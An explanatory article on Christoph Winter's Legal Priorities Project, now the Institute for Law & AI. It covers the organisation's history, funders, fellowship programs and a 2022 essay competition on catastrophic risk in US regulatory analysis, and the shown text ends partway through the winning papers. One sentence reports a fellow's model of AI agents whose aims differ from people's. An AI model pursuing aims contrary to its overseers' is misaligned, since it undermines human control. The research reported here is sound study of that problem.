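# Christoph Winter's programs to bring legal scholars into work on AI and existential risk

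## Winter, his organisation and its funders

Christoph Winter is Assistant Professor of Law and AI at the University of Cambridge. He founded and directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a nonprofit that studies the legal problems AI raises and advises governments on them. Winter and three colleagues launched it in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). Alongside research, LPP did field-building, which means working to increase the number of people who research or practise in an area. It ran fellowships, a writing competition, conferences and networks to draw lawyers and legal academics into work on existential risk, the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. LawAI continues the fellowships and events, now only on AI.

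When LPP began, Winter taught law at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City, and was a visiting scholar in psychology at Harvard. He still held both posts when he was interviewed for the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). His doctoral work dealt with utilitarianism and criminal law. He and Eric Martínez, one of his co-founders, later ran surveys and experiments on how lawyers and lay people think about the legal protection of future generations. More recently, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, he advised the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models, while it drafted the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for the companies that build them. In July 2025 he urged a committee of the European Parliament to require law-following AI, meaning AI agents built to refuse to follow illegal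 orders or use illegal means. He and three others wrote the *Fordham Law Review* article that introduced the idea.

### From a student group to an institute

LPP grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. According to the Legal Priorities Project's launch announcement in August 2020, members of the group had the idea in autumn 2018. Winter led the project. The other founders were Cullen O'Keefe of the AI company OpenAI; Martínez, then at MIT; and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. By the time of the announcement, they had registered a US charity, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a first summer research fellowship. Later accounts date the beginning to 2019. According to *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's page about itself, Winter and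 Martínez met at Harvard that year. The page lists Schuett as Jonas Freund.

The founders wanted to establish a new research field, "legal priorities research". At the launch, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) explained that scholars would first work out which problems legal research should address to help with the world's most pressing ones, and then research those problems. Winter told Hear This Idea that the aim was to bring law to bear on the biggest global problems, whether or not lawyers would see them as the biggest problems within law. He added that nobody needs a particular moral view to set priorities, so long as they are open about their assumptions. LPP's own assumption was longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live far in the future is a key moral priority.

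The founders derived four areas of work from this: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. The research agenda that Winter, Schuett and Martínez published with colleagues in 2021 kept AI, synthetic biology and institutional design, added the study of legal research itself, and listed space governance and animal law as topics for later. The founders also considered setting up a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years. LawAI is still independent, although it now publishes a legal commentary on the EU's AI Act with the University of Cambridge.

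The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in the winter of 2023–24. On 28 November 2023 Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow, announced three new reports on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, with a link to LPP's old web address (EA Forum, *Institute for Law and AI*). On 7 February 2024 LawAI (2024) advertised its summer fellowship there under the new name, adding "formerly the Legal Priorities Project" in brackets. The legal entity remained Legal Priorities Inc, and ProPublica lists its tax filings under that name (*Legal Priorities Inc*).

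### Why the founders wanted a field

A reader of the launch announcement suggested that the Legal Priorities Project approach law graduates whose firms had postponed their start dates because of the pandemic. The project replied that it was limiting its search for collaborators. It wanted a base of good work first, to secure the field's reputation.

By 2022, the main obstacle for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had become hiring senior legal researchers who already knew longtermism or existential risk, which its annual report for that year called its "main bottleneck". Early that year LPP had advertised one visiting and three permanent posts for senior researchers and received 79 applications, 38 of them from full, associate or assistant professors. It made one offer, to Maas. The report said that many applicants were highly qualified but most were very new to LPP's priorities. The numbers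 support the claim that qualified lawyers were interested and that few of them knew the subject. But they come from a single hiring round, and LPP set the criterion. An employer who asks for familiarity with a young school of thought will find few senior people who have it. Field-building was meant to increase the number of such people, for LPP and for other employers.

LawAI now gives broader reasons for field-building. It argues in its report for 2025 that AI raises too many legal questions for any one organisation, and that a system is fragile if its regulators and legislators depend on a single source of advice. O'Keefe, now the institute's director of research, writes in the report that he expects his team's impact to come mostly from outside scholars and practitioners who refine and apply its ideas.

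Some of LPP's early research served the same purpose. LPP called it "field-building inspired research" and gave its surveys of law professors as an example. In the best known, a global survey, Martínez and Winter asked legal academics how much their legal systems protect people living at various times, and how much they ought to. Winter told Hear This Idea that respondents put the present protection of people living more than 100 years from now at roughly a third of what it should be, a wider gap than for any other group in the survey, including animals and people outside the country. One result is a reason for some caution about the answers. Respondents rated environmental law as a better means of protecting future generations than law as a whole, which includes environmental law. Winter and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific case likelier than the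 general one that contains it. LPP could still use the survey in recruitment, to tell law professors that their colleagues already shared its concern.

### The change of direction in 2023

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) gave up much of this program in 2023. Its annual report for 2022, published after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, said it would work less on future generations in general and more on the risks of AI, with a greater focus on American law within that work. LPP wrote that recent breakthroughs had significantly shortened the expected wait for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It added in a footnote that it had not foreseen this two and a half years earlier. LPP reasoned that if such systems were close, an American company was more likely to build them, which made US law more important. It also expected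 short reports to reach decision-makers sooner than journal articles, and saw less value in the surveys it had designed, with a longer wait in mind, to win over legal academics.

Other reasons concerned the audience. After ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 were released, legal scholars and policymakers took AI seriously. LPP saw this as an opening, but feared that they would act on AI's power while ignoring the problem of controlling it. Researchers had also begun to agree on measures worth pursuing, such as safety evaluations and control over computing power, and lawyers could help add detail to them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose owners had given heavily to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022, and LPP then found academics and policymakers less receptive to work labelled longtermist. LPP also believed that it had already made much of the case for protecting future generations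 and would gain less from repeating it, though this rests on its own assessment of its success.

The argument from short timelines also weakens the case for field-building, since a student who enters a fellowship this summer may need years to reach a position of influence. LPP nevertheless said it would keep its fellowships and similar activities, which it called crucial for getting more people to work out what law can do about specific risks, while moving away from research inspired by field-building. LawAI's page now gives a shorter account, which does not mention longtermism or FTX. It says that the staff looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and saw a lack of rigorous legal research on it.

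### Who paid

LPP's early money came from donors in or close to effective altruism. The first was Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave two rounds of funding on the advice of Effective Giving, which counsels wealthy donors. LPP did not publish the amounts. According to ProPublica, the US charity's total revenue for 2020 was $156,499, so it cannot have received more than that from him that year.

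LPP received two grants in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $265,000 for general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In that process, six advisers estimated the value of giving more or less money to each applicant, and donors decided how much weight to give each adviser. The fund designed the method to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so a grant does not imply that all six were impressed. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund within effective altruism, gave LPP $135,000 to hire two researchers and an operations manager, and published its reasons under the title *May 2021* (2021). Daniel Eth, who assessed the application, thought the research agenda well written and the team's academic credentials unusually good. He was "not completely sold" on the plan because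 he doubted that principled academic arguments often cause governments to adopt policies. He still supported the grant because he thought the idea was plausible enough to try and little would be lost if it failed.

The largest early donor was the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm. By July 2022 it had given or promised LPP nearly $1.2 million, according to *Institute for Law and AI*, a user-edited entry on the EA Forum. Some of that money paid for the 2022 writing competition. LPP put its total fundraising for 2022 at about $1.3 million, so if the forum's figure is right and all the money arrived, the Future Fund supplied most of that year's income. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, later added a note to a post he had co-written, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), reporting that the fund's team had resigned and FTX had filed for bankruptcy.

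Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, filled part of the gap with three grants totalling $279,000. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* dates the smallest to February 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates the largest to June. The other grant, of $75,000, went to the summer research fellowship. In 2023 the fellowship's funder had agreed to pay only if suitable people applied, the Legal Priorities Project told a reader of the announcement. For 2024, the best guide to the donors is Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which lists grants from the donors' tax filings.

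| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2020 | Ben Delo, two rounds | Not published | Early funding | Legal Priorities Project |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $265,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $135,000 | Three hires | Long-Term Future Fund |
| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Nearly $1.2 million | Not itemised | EA Forum |
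| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $34,000 | Research on litigation in South Asia | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $170,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 (under 2024 in tax filings) | Open Philanthropy | $75,000 | Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | $4,974,689 | "International" | Grantable |
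| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $245,000 | General charitable purpose | Grantable |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $15,000 | Research on global governance institutions | Grantable |

The largest sum in the table, nearly $5 million, came through National Philanthropic Trust, and its original donor is not identified. The trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts into which a donor pays money and from which the donor later recommends grants. Its tax filing lists the trust as the giver, so the person or foundation behind a grant can stay unknown. Vanguard Charitable works the same way. In 2023 the trust gave LPP exactly $34,000, the sum that Open Philanthropy had recommended for litigation research, so that grant probably went through the trust. This does not identify the source of the nearly $5 million, since the trust serves many donors. The table is also incomplete, because Grantable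 lists about $5.5 million in grants for 2021 to 2024, roughly half of the $10.8 million in contributions that the organisation reported for those years.

That one grant greatly changed the organisation's finances. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $225,945, less than two and a half months of spending at that year's rate. Revenue rose from $963,314 in 2023 to $7,852,814 in 2024, and net assets were about $6 million by that December, according to ProPublica. Spending grew after the money came in. LPP spent about $1.1 million in 2022, when it had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff, 1.1 of them for field-building. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025 and grew from 20 to 28 people during the year. Staff costs were about 71 per cent of the 2025 total. The remaining $1.5 million or so also covered offices and contractors, so the programs' direct costs, including events and fellows' pay but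 not staff time, were below that amount.

### The donors and the direction of the field

When a few like-minded donors fund a young academic field, they can steer it without interfering in any paper, because they choose which questions get a salary or a fellowship. Scholars who rank the dangers differently find no comparable money. LPP's history gives some support to this worry. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for particular people to work on particular topics, and Eth thought one likely benefit was that LPP would lend academic credibility to longtermist ideas. Open Philanthropy also supported other routes into the subject, so a young lawyer who turned from LPP to a rival program could easily have met the same funder there. It recommended $846,265 for an organisation that builds the academic field of AI law (Open Philanthropy, *The Vista Institute for AI Policy*). In May 2017, before LPP existed,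 it had recommended $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance at a law school in Los Angeles (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law*).

This is a general objection to philanthropy in small fields, and it does not come from a critic who has named LawAI. Eth's doubts were about whether legal scholarship influences policy, and he backed the grant despite them. His support is slight evidence against the objection, because it means at least one donor paid for work whose premise he only half accepted.

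In its report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers, some of which were cutting back, and said it wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors. It conceded that this is hard, almost by definition, for anyone who works on neglected topics. LawAI has since found at least one other channel to donors. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends it to them on the grounds that lawmakers need its expertise and that lawyers it trained have reached influential positions, though it doesn't name any of those lawyers.

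LawAI now describes its supporters as a diverse group of organisations and individuals and presents itself as independent of "commercial or political influences". It has fewer commercial ties than it once did. In 2022 two of LPP's five directors, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI; both left the board in September 2023, and none of the four directors in the 2025 report works for an AI company. Fees for services made up only 1.9 per cent of revenue in 2024. But the objection is about philanthropists, whom LawAI's claim of independence does not cover, and outsiders have little information about its donors. LawAI names none in the finances section of its 2025 report, and about two thirds of its contributions in 2024 came through the two donor-advised-fund managers.

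## The research fellowships

The summer research fellowship is the oldest of the programs. LPP held the first one in 2020, before its own official launch, and LawAI is now taking applications for the summer of 2027. LawAI pays fellows to do legal research for two or three months with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. In 2026 it added a winter round and advertised a two-year academic fellowship for people who want to become law professors in the United States.

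### From application to paper

In the 2025 American track, for example, applicants sent LawAI an academic CV and a form that took about 15 minutes. Candidates who got further had a half-hour interview on how they thought about the development of AI and its effects on society and law. They discussed their research interests and goals with a member of staff in a second interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Applicants did not need to have worked on AI before.

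Each fellow then drew up a research plan with a mentor. Some spent the summer on a single long piece, such as a law review article or a policy report, and others did legal research for several staff projects. Fellows agreed on the topic with their mentor and had more freedom in choosing the form. They worked full time for 8 to 12 weeks, mostly from home, presented their research to the team and commented on each other's work. LawAI paid fellows $1,500 a week and covered the costs of a week together in Washington. It also helped them plan their careers and offered the possibility of later grants or jobs.

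A fellowship doesn't always end in a published paper. In a comment on LawAI's *Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* (2024), a reader asked whether the results would be collected. LawAI replied that fellows might write for publication, but might also produce internal notes or private pieces for particular readers. Outsiders can therefore judge only the part of the fellows' work that is published.

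### Who chooses the topic

In 2020 and 2021, the Legal Priorities Project encouraged applicants to propose a research topic, and most of those it selected spent the summer on the one they had proposed. In 2021, Marta Kartawik worked on the economic regulation of AI, including the role of competition agencies, while Daniel Bertram studied legal frameworks for extreme climate change. The fellows also ran weekly discussion groups on subjects such as biological risks and space governance.

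Some of the work had little visible connection with LPP's aims. The *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review*, two of the most prestigious American law journals, accepted articles that Colin Bradley had worked on as a fellow in 2021. One takes its name from a Supreme Court case about trade union fees. The other concerns whether states must count the whole population when they draw electoral districts. LPP could present these publications as a sign of the fellows' quality, but they are weaker evidence that the fellowship produced research on existential risk.

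LPP then decided that future fellows would choose from a list drawn up by LPP and partner organisations, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the research. It lists no fellowship for 2022. The next round, in 2023, followed LPP's shift towards AI, and all nine topics suggested in the Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023) dealt with AI. They included liability for harm from transformative AI, First Amendment obstacles to regulation, the design of an international AI organisation, and a syllabus for a university course. LPP would consider proposals on its other subjects only "in exceptional cases".

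LawAI relaxed the procedure in 2024. Fellows picked a question with their supervisor and could suggest their own topics, as long as these concerned the risks of transformative AI. Later rounds kept this arrangement. Fellows now have much less say in the subject than in the question, and Bertram's climate project would probably no longer qualify.

### Applications and places

LPP accepted six of 72 applicants (8 per cent) in 2020 and 15 of 148 (10 per cent) in 2021. The share of applicants from the world's top 20 law schools, which LPP used as a mark of quality, fell from 63 to 24 per cent. The number of applicants from those schools also fell, from about 45 to about 36, so the larger pool does not fully explain the lower share.

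The 2023 round opened late, with applications closing on 6 July. A reader of the announcement reported a law student's objection that students at good schools would have settled their summer plans well before late June. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) agreed, but explained that its funder had made the money conditional on suitable applicants because of the late start, so LPP risked only the time it spent on advertising. It received 864 applications. Only 122 (14 per cent) came from the United States, although LPP had just decided to concentrate more on American law. In 2024, when the deadline was in February, it received 638 applications, about a quarter fewer.

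LawAI reported that its seasonal fellowships (the summer and winter rounds) received 6,089 applications for 2025, 9.5 times the number in 2024. Applications were lower in 2024 than in 2023, and the 2025 total was about seven times the 2023 total.

The same report counts 4,971 applications for the summer fellowship alone, "a 6.8x increase over the previous year", which does not seem to fit LawAI's other figures. If this means 6.8 times as many, there were about 731 summer applications in 2024, more than the 638 LawAI gives for the whole program. LawAI does not explain the mismatch, but most likely it calculated its two multiples differently. The increase from 638 to 4,971 is 4,333, which is 6.8 times 638, so LawAI probably divided the increase by the old figure here and the new total by the old figure for the other multiple. If so, all 638 applications in 2024 were for the summer, which makes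 sense because there was no winter round yet, and there were 7.8 times as many summer applications in 2025. The remaining 1,118 applications in 2025 were presumably for the first winter fellowship, whose deadline fell in October.

Even if the totals are right, they measure how many people heard of the fellowship and were willing to spend fifteen minutes applying. In November 2024, *Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship 2025 (Stipend of $15,000)* (Ogar, 2024) advertised the coming round on Opportunity Desk, a website that lists openings for young people around the world. One person can also submit several applications, because LawAI lets people apply to more than one track and now requires a separate application for each. LawAI has not reported how many applicants in 2025 had the legal training it asks for, so it is unclear whether the number of strong candidates grew ninefold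 or hardly at all.

The organisation seems not to have published the number of fellows for any round after 2021, but its finances give some idea. Open Philanthropy's $75,000 grant for the fellowship would have covered seven stipends at the 2023 rate of $10,000, although LPP may have added other funds. In 2025 the fellows' pay came out of the roughly $1.5 million that LawAI spent on everything except staff. The University of Hamburg's *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law) 2025* (2025) gives the pay for the EU track as €1,200 a week, the lowest rate that summer. If LawAI had spent the whole $1.5 million on eight-week fellowships at that rate, it could have paid about 150 people, equal to 3 per cent of the number of summer applications. The true acceptance rate must have been well below that.

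| Round | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 72 | 6 | 8% | Unknown |
| Summer 2021 | 148 | 15 | 10% | Unknown |
| Summer 2023 | 864 | Unknown | Unknown | $10,000 in total |
| Summer 2024 | 638 | Unknown | Unknown | $10,000 in total |
| Summer 2025 | 4,971 | Unknown | Below 3% | $1,500 a week (US track) |
| Winter 2026 | About 1,118 | Unknown | Unknown | $1,500 a week (US track) |
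| Summer 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $1,500–$2,400 a week |
| Summer 2027 | Open until 29 January | – | – | $2,000 a week and $10,000 for relocation (US track) |

### Three tracks and a winter round

Fellows now join one of three tracks, which match LawAI's research teams. The US track deals with American law and policy, and the EU track mainly with the AI Act. Legal Frontiers is for new legal ideas. In 2025 its fellows could work on either AI agents or international regulatory institutions. For 2027 its main subjects are law-following AI and automated governance, the use of AI for the work of government. Legal Frontiers is the only track that regularly considers people without legal training, such as economists and computer scientists. Those who want to do technical research have to find their own technical supervisor.

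The first Winter Research Fellowship ran from 12 January to 24 April 2026 in all three tracks. LawAI kept the previous summer's terms, with at least eight weeks of mostly remote work and one week in person. It paid fellows $1,500 a week in the US track and €1,200 in the EU track.

The summer rounds have since become longer, better paid and more tied to a particular place. LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* (2026) describes a fixed ten-week program with a weekly stipend that depended on track, seniority and whether the fellow worked in person. EU fellows in Cambridge were to receive €2,000 a week, and remote fellows less. For the summer of 2027, LawAI offers US fellows $2,000 a week and another $10,000 if they move to Washington, so a fellow who moves there for ten weeks will receive $30,000, three times the 2023 stipend. EU fellows will receive £1,000 a week, plus a £7,000 relocation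 payment if they move to Cambridge for the whole period. Legal Frontiers remains mostly remote.

LawAI says it moved to in-person work so that fellows can build contacts with the team and, in Washington, with people in policy. It now considers whether law students can attend in person when it selects fellows for the US track. LawAI will consider remote arrangements for people with family commitments, for example, and it promises help with visas but cannot guarantee them. The 15 fellows in 2021 came from ten countries on four continents, and such an international group may be harder to assemble if most fellows have to live in Washington or Cambridge.

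### The academic fellowship

In the United States, aspiring law professors often spend a year or two at a law school as visiting assistant professors or fellows, and use the time to write the articles that hiring committees will read. The Law & AI Academic Fellowship is meant as an alternative to these posts. LawAI offers fellows $130,000 a year for two years, with a possible third, and does not require them to teach. Each fellow has an academic mentor and practises job interviews with LawAI's affiliates. Seasonal fellows can serve as research assistants. Nearly everyone in the summer program returns to a degree or another job after a few months, whereas this fellowship pays for most of the preparation for a permanent academic post. Because a professor can teach the subject for decades, the fellowship is the most direct attempt so far to build an academic field.

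LawAI funds the fellowship with donations. To address the concern that donors could steer the results, it promises not to let outside funders choose fellows or direct their research, although employees who have donated to LawAI may take part in hiring. Fellows choose their own questions, draw their own conclusions and publish without asking permission, and they may criticise LawAI and its donors.

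These promises apply once a fellow is in post, but LawAI has more influence during selection. It chooses people partly by how well their research interests match its own, and asks whether those interests are broad enough for the changes it expects from transformative AI. A scholar who expects AI to change much less would find it harder to be selected, even though fellows are free to argue that view. Law schools also select by research interests, but their preferences differ from school to school.

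Applications closed on 31 July 2026. LawAI seems not to have announced whom it chose, and it may allow some fellows to start as late as September 2027, so it will be some time before anyone knows whether they get faculty posts. At least one university has created a similar position. The University of Alabama School of Law's *Law Visiting Professorship* is for a first "AI Risk Governance Fellow", whom the school will prepare for the faculty job market. Yonathan Arbel, who leads the school's AI initiative, is a research affiliate of LawAI.

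### What the fellows did next

Many of the fellows whose later work is public stayed involved with the organisation. Two of the six 2020 fellows, Cecil Abungu and Lisa Forsberg, became research affiliates of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). Abungu then won grants for further work on longtermism and organised a fellowship for outstanding students in Africa, so the first small round led to another recruitment program. He is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. A third 2020 fellow, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, later won LPP's writing competition.

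Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos, both fellows in 2021, joined the staff as full-time researchers. Maas used the fellowship to work on a series of essays about the governance of transformative AI. A few months later, LPP made him the only offer in its search for senior researchers. One summer's fellowship can hardly explain the offer, and he probably already knew the field well when he started.

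The fellowship had a clearer effect on Villalobos's work. According to LawAI's *José Jaime Villalobos*, he began by studying the limits of collective decision-making about existential risks. During the summer he turned to impact litigation, the use of court cases to bring about wider change, and he continued that work as a member of staff. His report also informed an LPP project on lawsuits that could reduce biological risks. He now works on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Another 2021 fellow, Amal Sethi, later organised a conference with LPP.

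Kevin Frazier's fellowship produced a syllabus on law and AI for other teachers to use. According to LawAI's *Kevin Frazier*, it was the first open-source syllabus on the subject, and he supplemented it with recorded lectures from law schools and research institutions. LPP had listed such a syllabus among its topics in 2023. Frazier now works at the University of Texas School of Law and is a LawAI affiliate.

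LawAI presents three former summer fellows in its report for 2025, one from each track, and two of them now work for it as Research Scholars. Alexandra Jumper, from the US track, had been a lawyer at the State Department, practised at a law firm and clerked for two federal judges. Her published biography mentions no work on AI before LawAI. Madalina Nicolai, from the EU track, had already been a fellow at an AI think tank, where she studied how companies should report tests of their models. Henry Thompson is an economist at the University of Mississippi who studies AI and existential risk, though his biography doesn't show whether he began before or after he applied. As a fellow he built a simple model of AI agents whose aims differ from people's, and found that ordinary constraints, such as limited budgets and government penalties, can lead such agents to behave normally.

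LawAI's website profiles of three other fellows, Corin Katzke, Jennifer Lee and William Dinneen, show the same mixture. Katzke had worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, before he went to law school, so LawAI did not introduce him to the subject. Lee came from the Commerce Department and the White House, after earlier jobs at civil rights and policy organisations. Dinneen had been a data scientist in academic research. Lee's and Dinneen's biographies suggest that they were new to the subject, as Jumper's does, but biographies don't record what people intended. A government lawyer who applies for a fellowship in AI law has already decided that the subject is worth a summer's work, and might have found another way into it.

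The selection also favours people who have thought about these risks. In 2023 LPP did not ask for experience with AI, but the first question on the application form was how familiar applicants were with the debate about existential risk from AI, and the second was what motivated them to work on it. LawAI's later calls use broader language, although an effective altruism website still listed the EU track in 2026, as *Research Fellow, EU Law (Summer 2026)*. Statements from two fellows suggest that the programs also change people's career plans. An anonymous fellow from 2021 had felt tied to the field of a doctorate and now saw "other exciting career paths". Julius Hattingh, a Legal Frontiers fellow in 2025, was "quite confident" that his time at LawAI had changed the course of his career. Hattingh's statement is stronger evidence because he gave his name and has since published on AI transparency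 rules, but LawAI chose both statements for publication.

LawAI's best-documented influence on government careers is at the European AI Office, and it comes mostly through Research Scholar posts rather than the fellowships. LawAI reports that two former Research Scholars started work there in 2025 and that two more had accepted offers for 2026. One former summer fellow was due to start in 2026. Research Scholars are employees with one-year posts, and LawAI's *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)* gives their salary as $100,000 to $121,000. LawAI recruits scholars on its EU team for their knowledge of EU law, and their job includes consulting for people involved in European AI regulation. Moving to the regulator is therefore a much smaller change for them than for someone leaving a summer program. The two groups can overlap, since Jumper and Nicolai were fellows before they became scholars,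 and LawAI does not report whether any of the four scholars had also been a fellow.

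## The 2022 writing competition on cost-benefit analysis

In 2022 LPP tried to attract experts by offering up to $72,500 in prize money for proposals on how US government agencies should account for catastrophes and future generations when they analyse new regulations. Few established professors can spare a whole summer for a fellowship, but they can enter a competition by writing just an essay.

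### Circular A-4

American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews their analyses. OMB explains how to do them in a guidance document called Circular A-4. LPP saw a chance to influence decisions across the whole government through this document, which was about to change. In January 2021 President Biden had asked OMB to modernise regulatory review and to promote, among other things, "the interests of future generations".

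LPP told entrants that the circular dated from 1993 and that OMB had last amended it in 2011. Both dates are wrong. OMB issued it on 17 September 2003 (OMB, *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4*) and proposed no changes until April 2023 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). LPP may have confused the circular with two executive orders on regulatory review, from 1993 and 2011, which OMB cites in the introduction to its draft (Yale Journal on Regulation, *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A-4*). The mistake did little harm to LPP's argument that an amendment would last because the government rarely changes the circular. By 2022 the 2003 text had been in force unchanged for 19 years, under presidents of both parties.

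LPP gave several reasons why analyses under the circular were likely to undercount catastrophes and future people. One was discounting, which gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Suppose a regulation would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion in 100 years' time. The expected loss is the probability times the cost, or $1 billion. The 2003 circular's two standard rates were 3 and 7 per cent a year, as the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, noted in joint comments with environmental groups. At 3 per cent, the $1 billion is worth about $52 million today, and at 7 per cent about $1.2 million. If the regulation cost $60 million today, it would fail a cost-benefit test at either rate. Michael Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), one of the winning entries, gives a more extreme example, in which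 a trillion-dollar harm 500 years from now, discounted at 5 per cent a year, is worth a little over $25 today.

The example also assumes that the one-in-1,000 chance is known. Nobody has a reliable figure for an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, and LPP complained that OMB offered too little guidance on improbable events with very large consequences. LPP also objected to the treatment of people outside the United States. OMB had told agencies in 2003 to focus on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) at George Washington University.

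The old system took some account of future people. OMB wrote in 2003 that today's society must give some consideration to the interests of future citizens, who cannot take part in the decision. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that the government already counted the effects of climate change up to 500 years ahead when it put a price on greenhouse gas emissions. LPP's complaint is stronger for other catastrophes, because agencies had no comparable method for them.

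### Prizes and judging

Each entry had to contain a one-page summary, a page of proposed regulatory text and an essay of up to 10,000 words defending it. LPP wanted proposals that the government could adopt at once, so it made feasibility one of the criteria. It discouraged entrants from arguing about the general discount rate, on the grounds that scholars had already debated it at length. Only adults living in the United States could enter, and they could submit work they had already published. The deadline was 31 July 2022.

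LPP planned one first prize of $30,000, up to four second prizes of $5,000 each and up to five third prizes of $2,500 each. Another $10,000 would go to a finalist whom OMB cited in the revised circular or whose wording it substantially adopted. LPP also promised $1,000 to anyone who referred a finalist. The FTX Future Fund paid for the competition on the recommendation of one anonymous person and Cullen O'Keefe, who sat on LPP's board.

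LPP conceded that this was a lot of money for an essay competition. It reasoned that few people knew enough to help, that most of them were busy, and that they would not otherwise choose so narrow a topic. In early conversations, some experts had told LPP that they were open to writing about it. LPP hoped to persuade them with the money and a panel of respected judges, whose participation showed that they took the topic seriously. It also expected a lasting effect, because researchers tend to return to topics they have written about and notice what their colleagues work on.

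Judging was anonymous and had two stages. One or more experts would first choose up to ten finalists, all of whom would receive a prize, and a panel would then rank them. The panel consisted of Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard Law School, Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois and Rich Theroux, a retired economist and branch chief at OIRA, the office entrants hoped to persuade. Rowell had written about discounting in regulation with Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA.

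The judges awarded six prizes, four fewer than the maximum. If the three winners below second place each received $2,500, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) paid out $47,500. LPP published the top three papers in its working paper series. Its report for 2022 gives application figures for its other programs but not for the competition, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the competition was.

### The three published papers

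The winner, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that agencies should keep using cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes rather than follow the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even if nobody knows how likely they are. Supporters of the principle often appeal to "deep uncertainty", where nobody can put a number on the probability. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and that every choice implies a bet on the probabilities, so it is better to estimate them openly and improve the estimate.

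He also argues that the precautionary principle often provides no guidance. Research on new pathogens might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it, so caution can justify either allowing the research or banning it. In its strictest form, the principle requires a regulator to choose the option with the least bad worst case. The regulator would then have to reject a drug that would probably save thousands of lives because of a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials had missed a serious danger.

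Phillips-Robins admitted that the numbers can mislead too. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. By that figure, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and an agency could justify almost any project by claiming a tiny effect that nobody can check. Phillips-Robins therefore proposed amending the circular to require agencies to make a convincing case in words as well as calculate costs and benefits. For risks on which no agency has yet proposed a regulation, he suggested a set of non-binding principles, including that agencies should not ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below some arbitrary threshold. He also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to send OIRA a yearly plan for the catastrophic risks in their area.

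Daniel Farber, who shared second place, accepts that deep uncertainty is real. In its 2003 circular, OMB had told agencies to describe several scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) objects that the circular did not explain how to construct the scenarios or use them. He surveys several methods and finds one, α-maxmin, especially attractive. An official picks the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then chooses a weight, α, for the worst. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. An official who sets α at 0.7 would count the harm as 0.7 × $10 billion + 0.3 × $1 billion, or $7.3 billion. A more optimistic official would choose a lower α and get a smaller figure.

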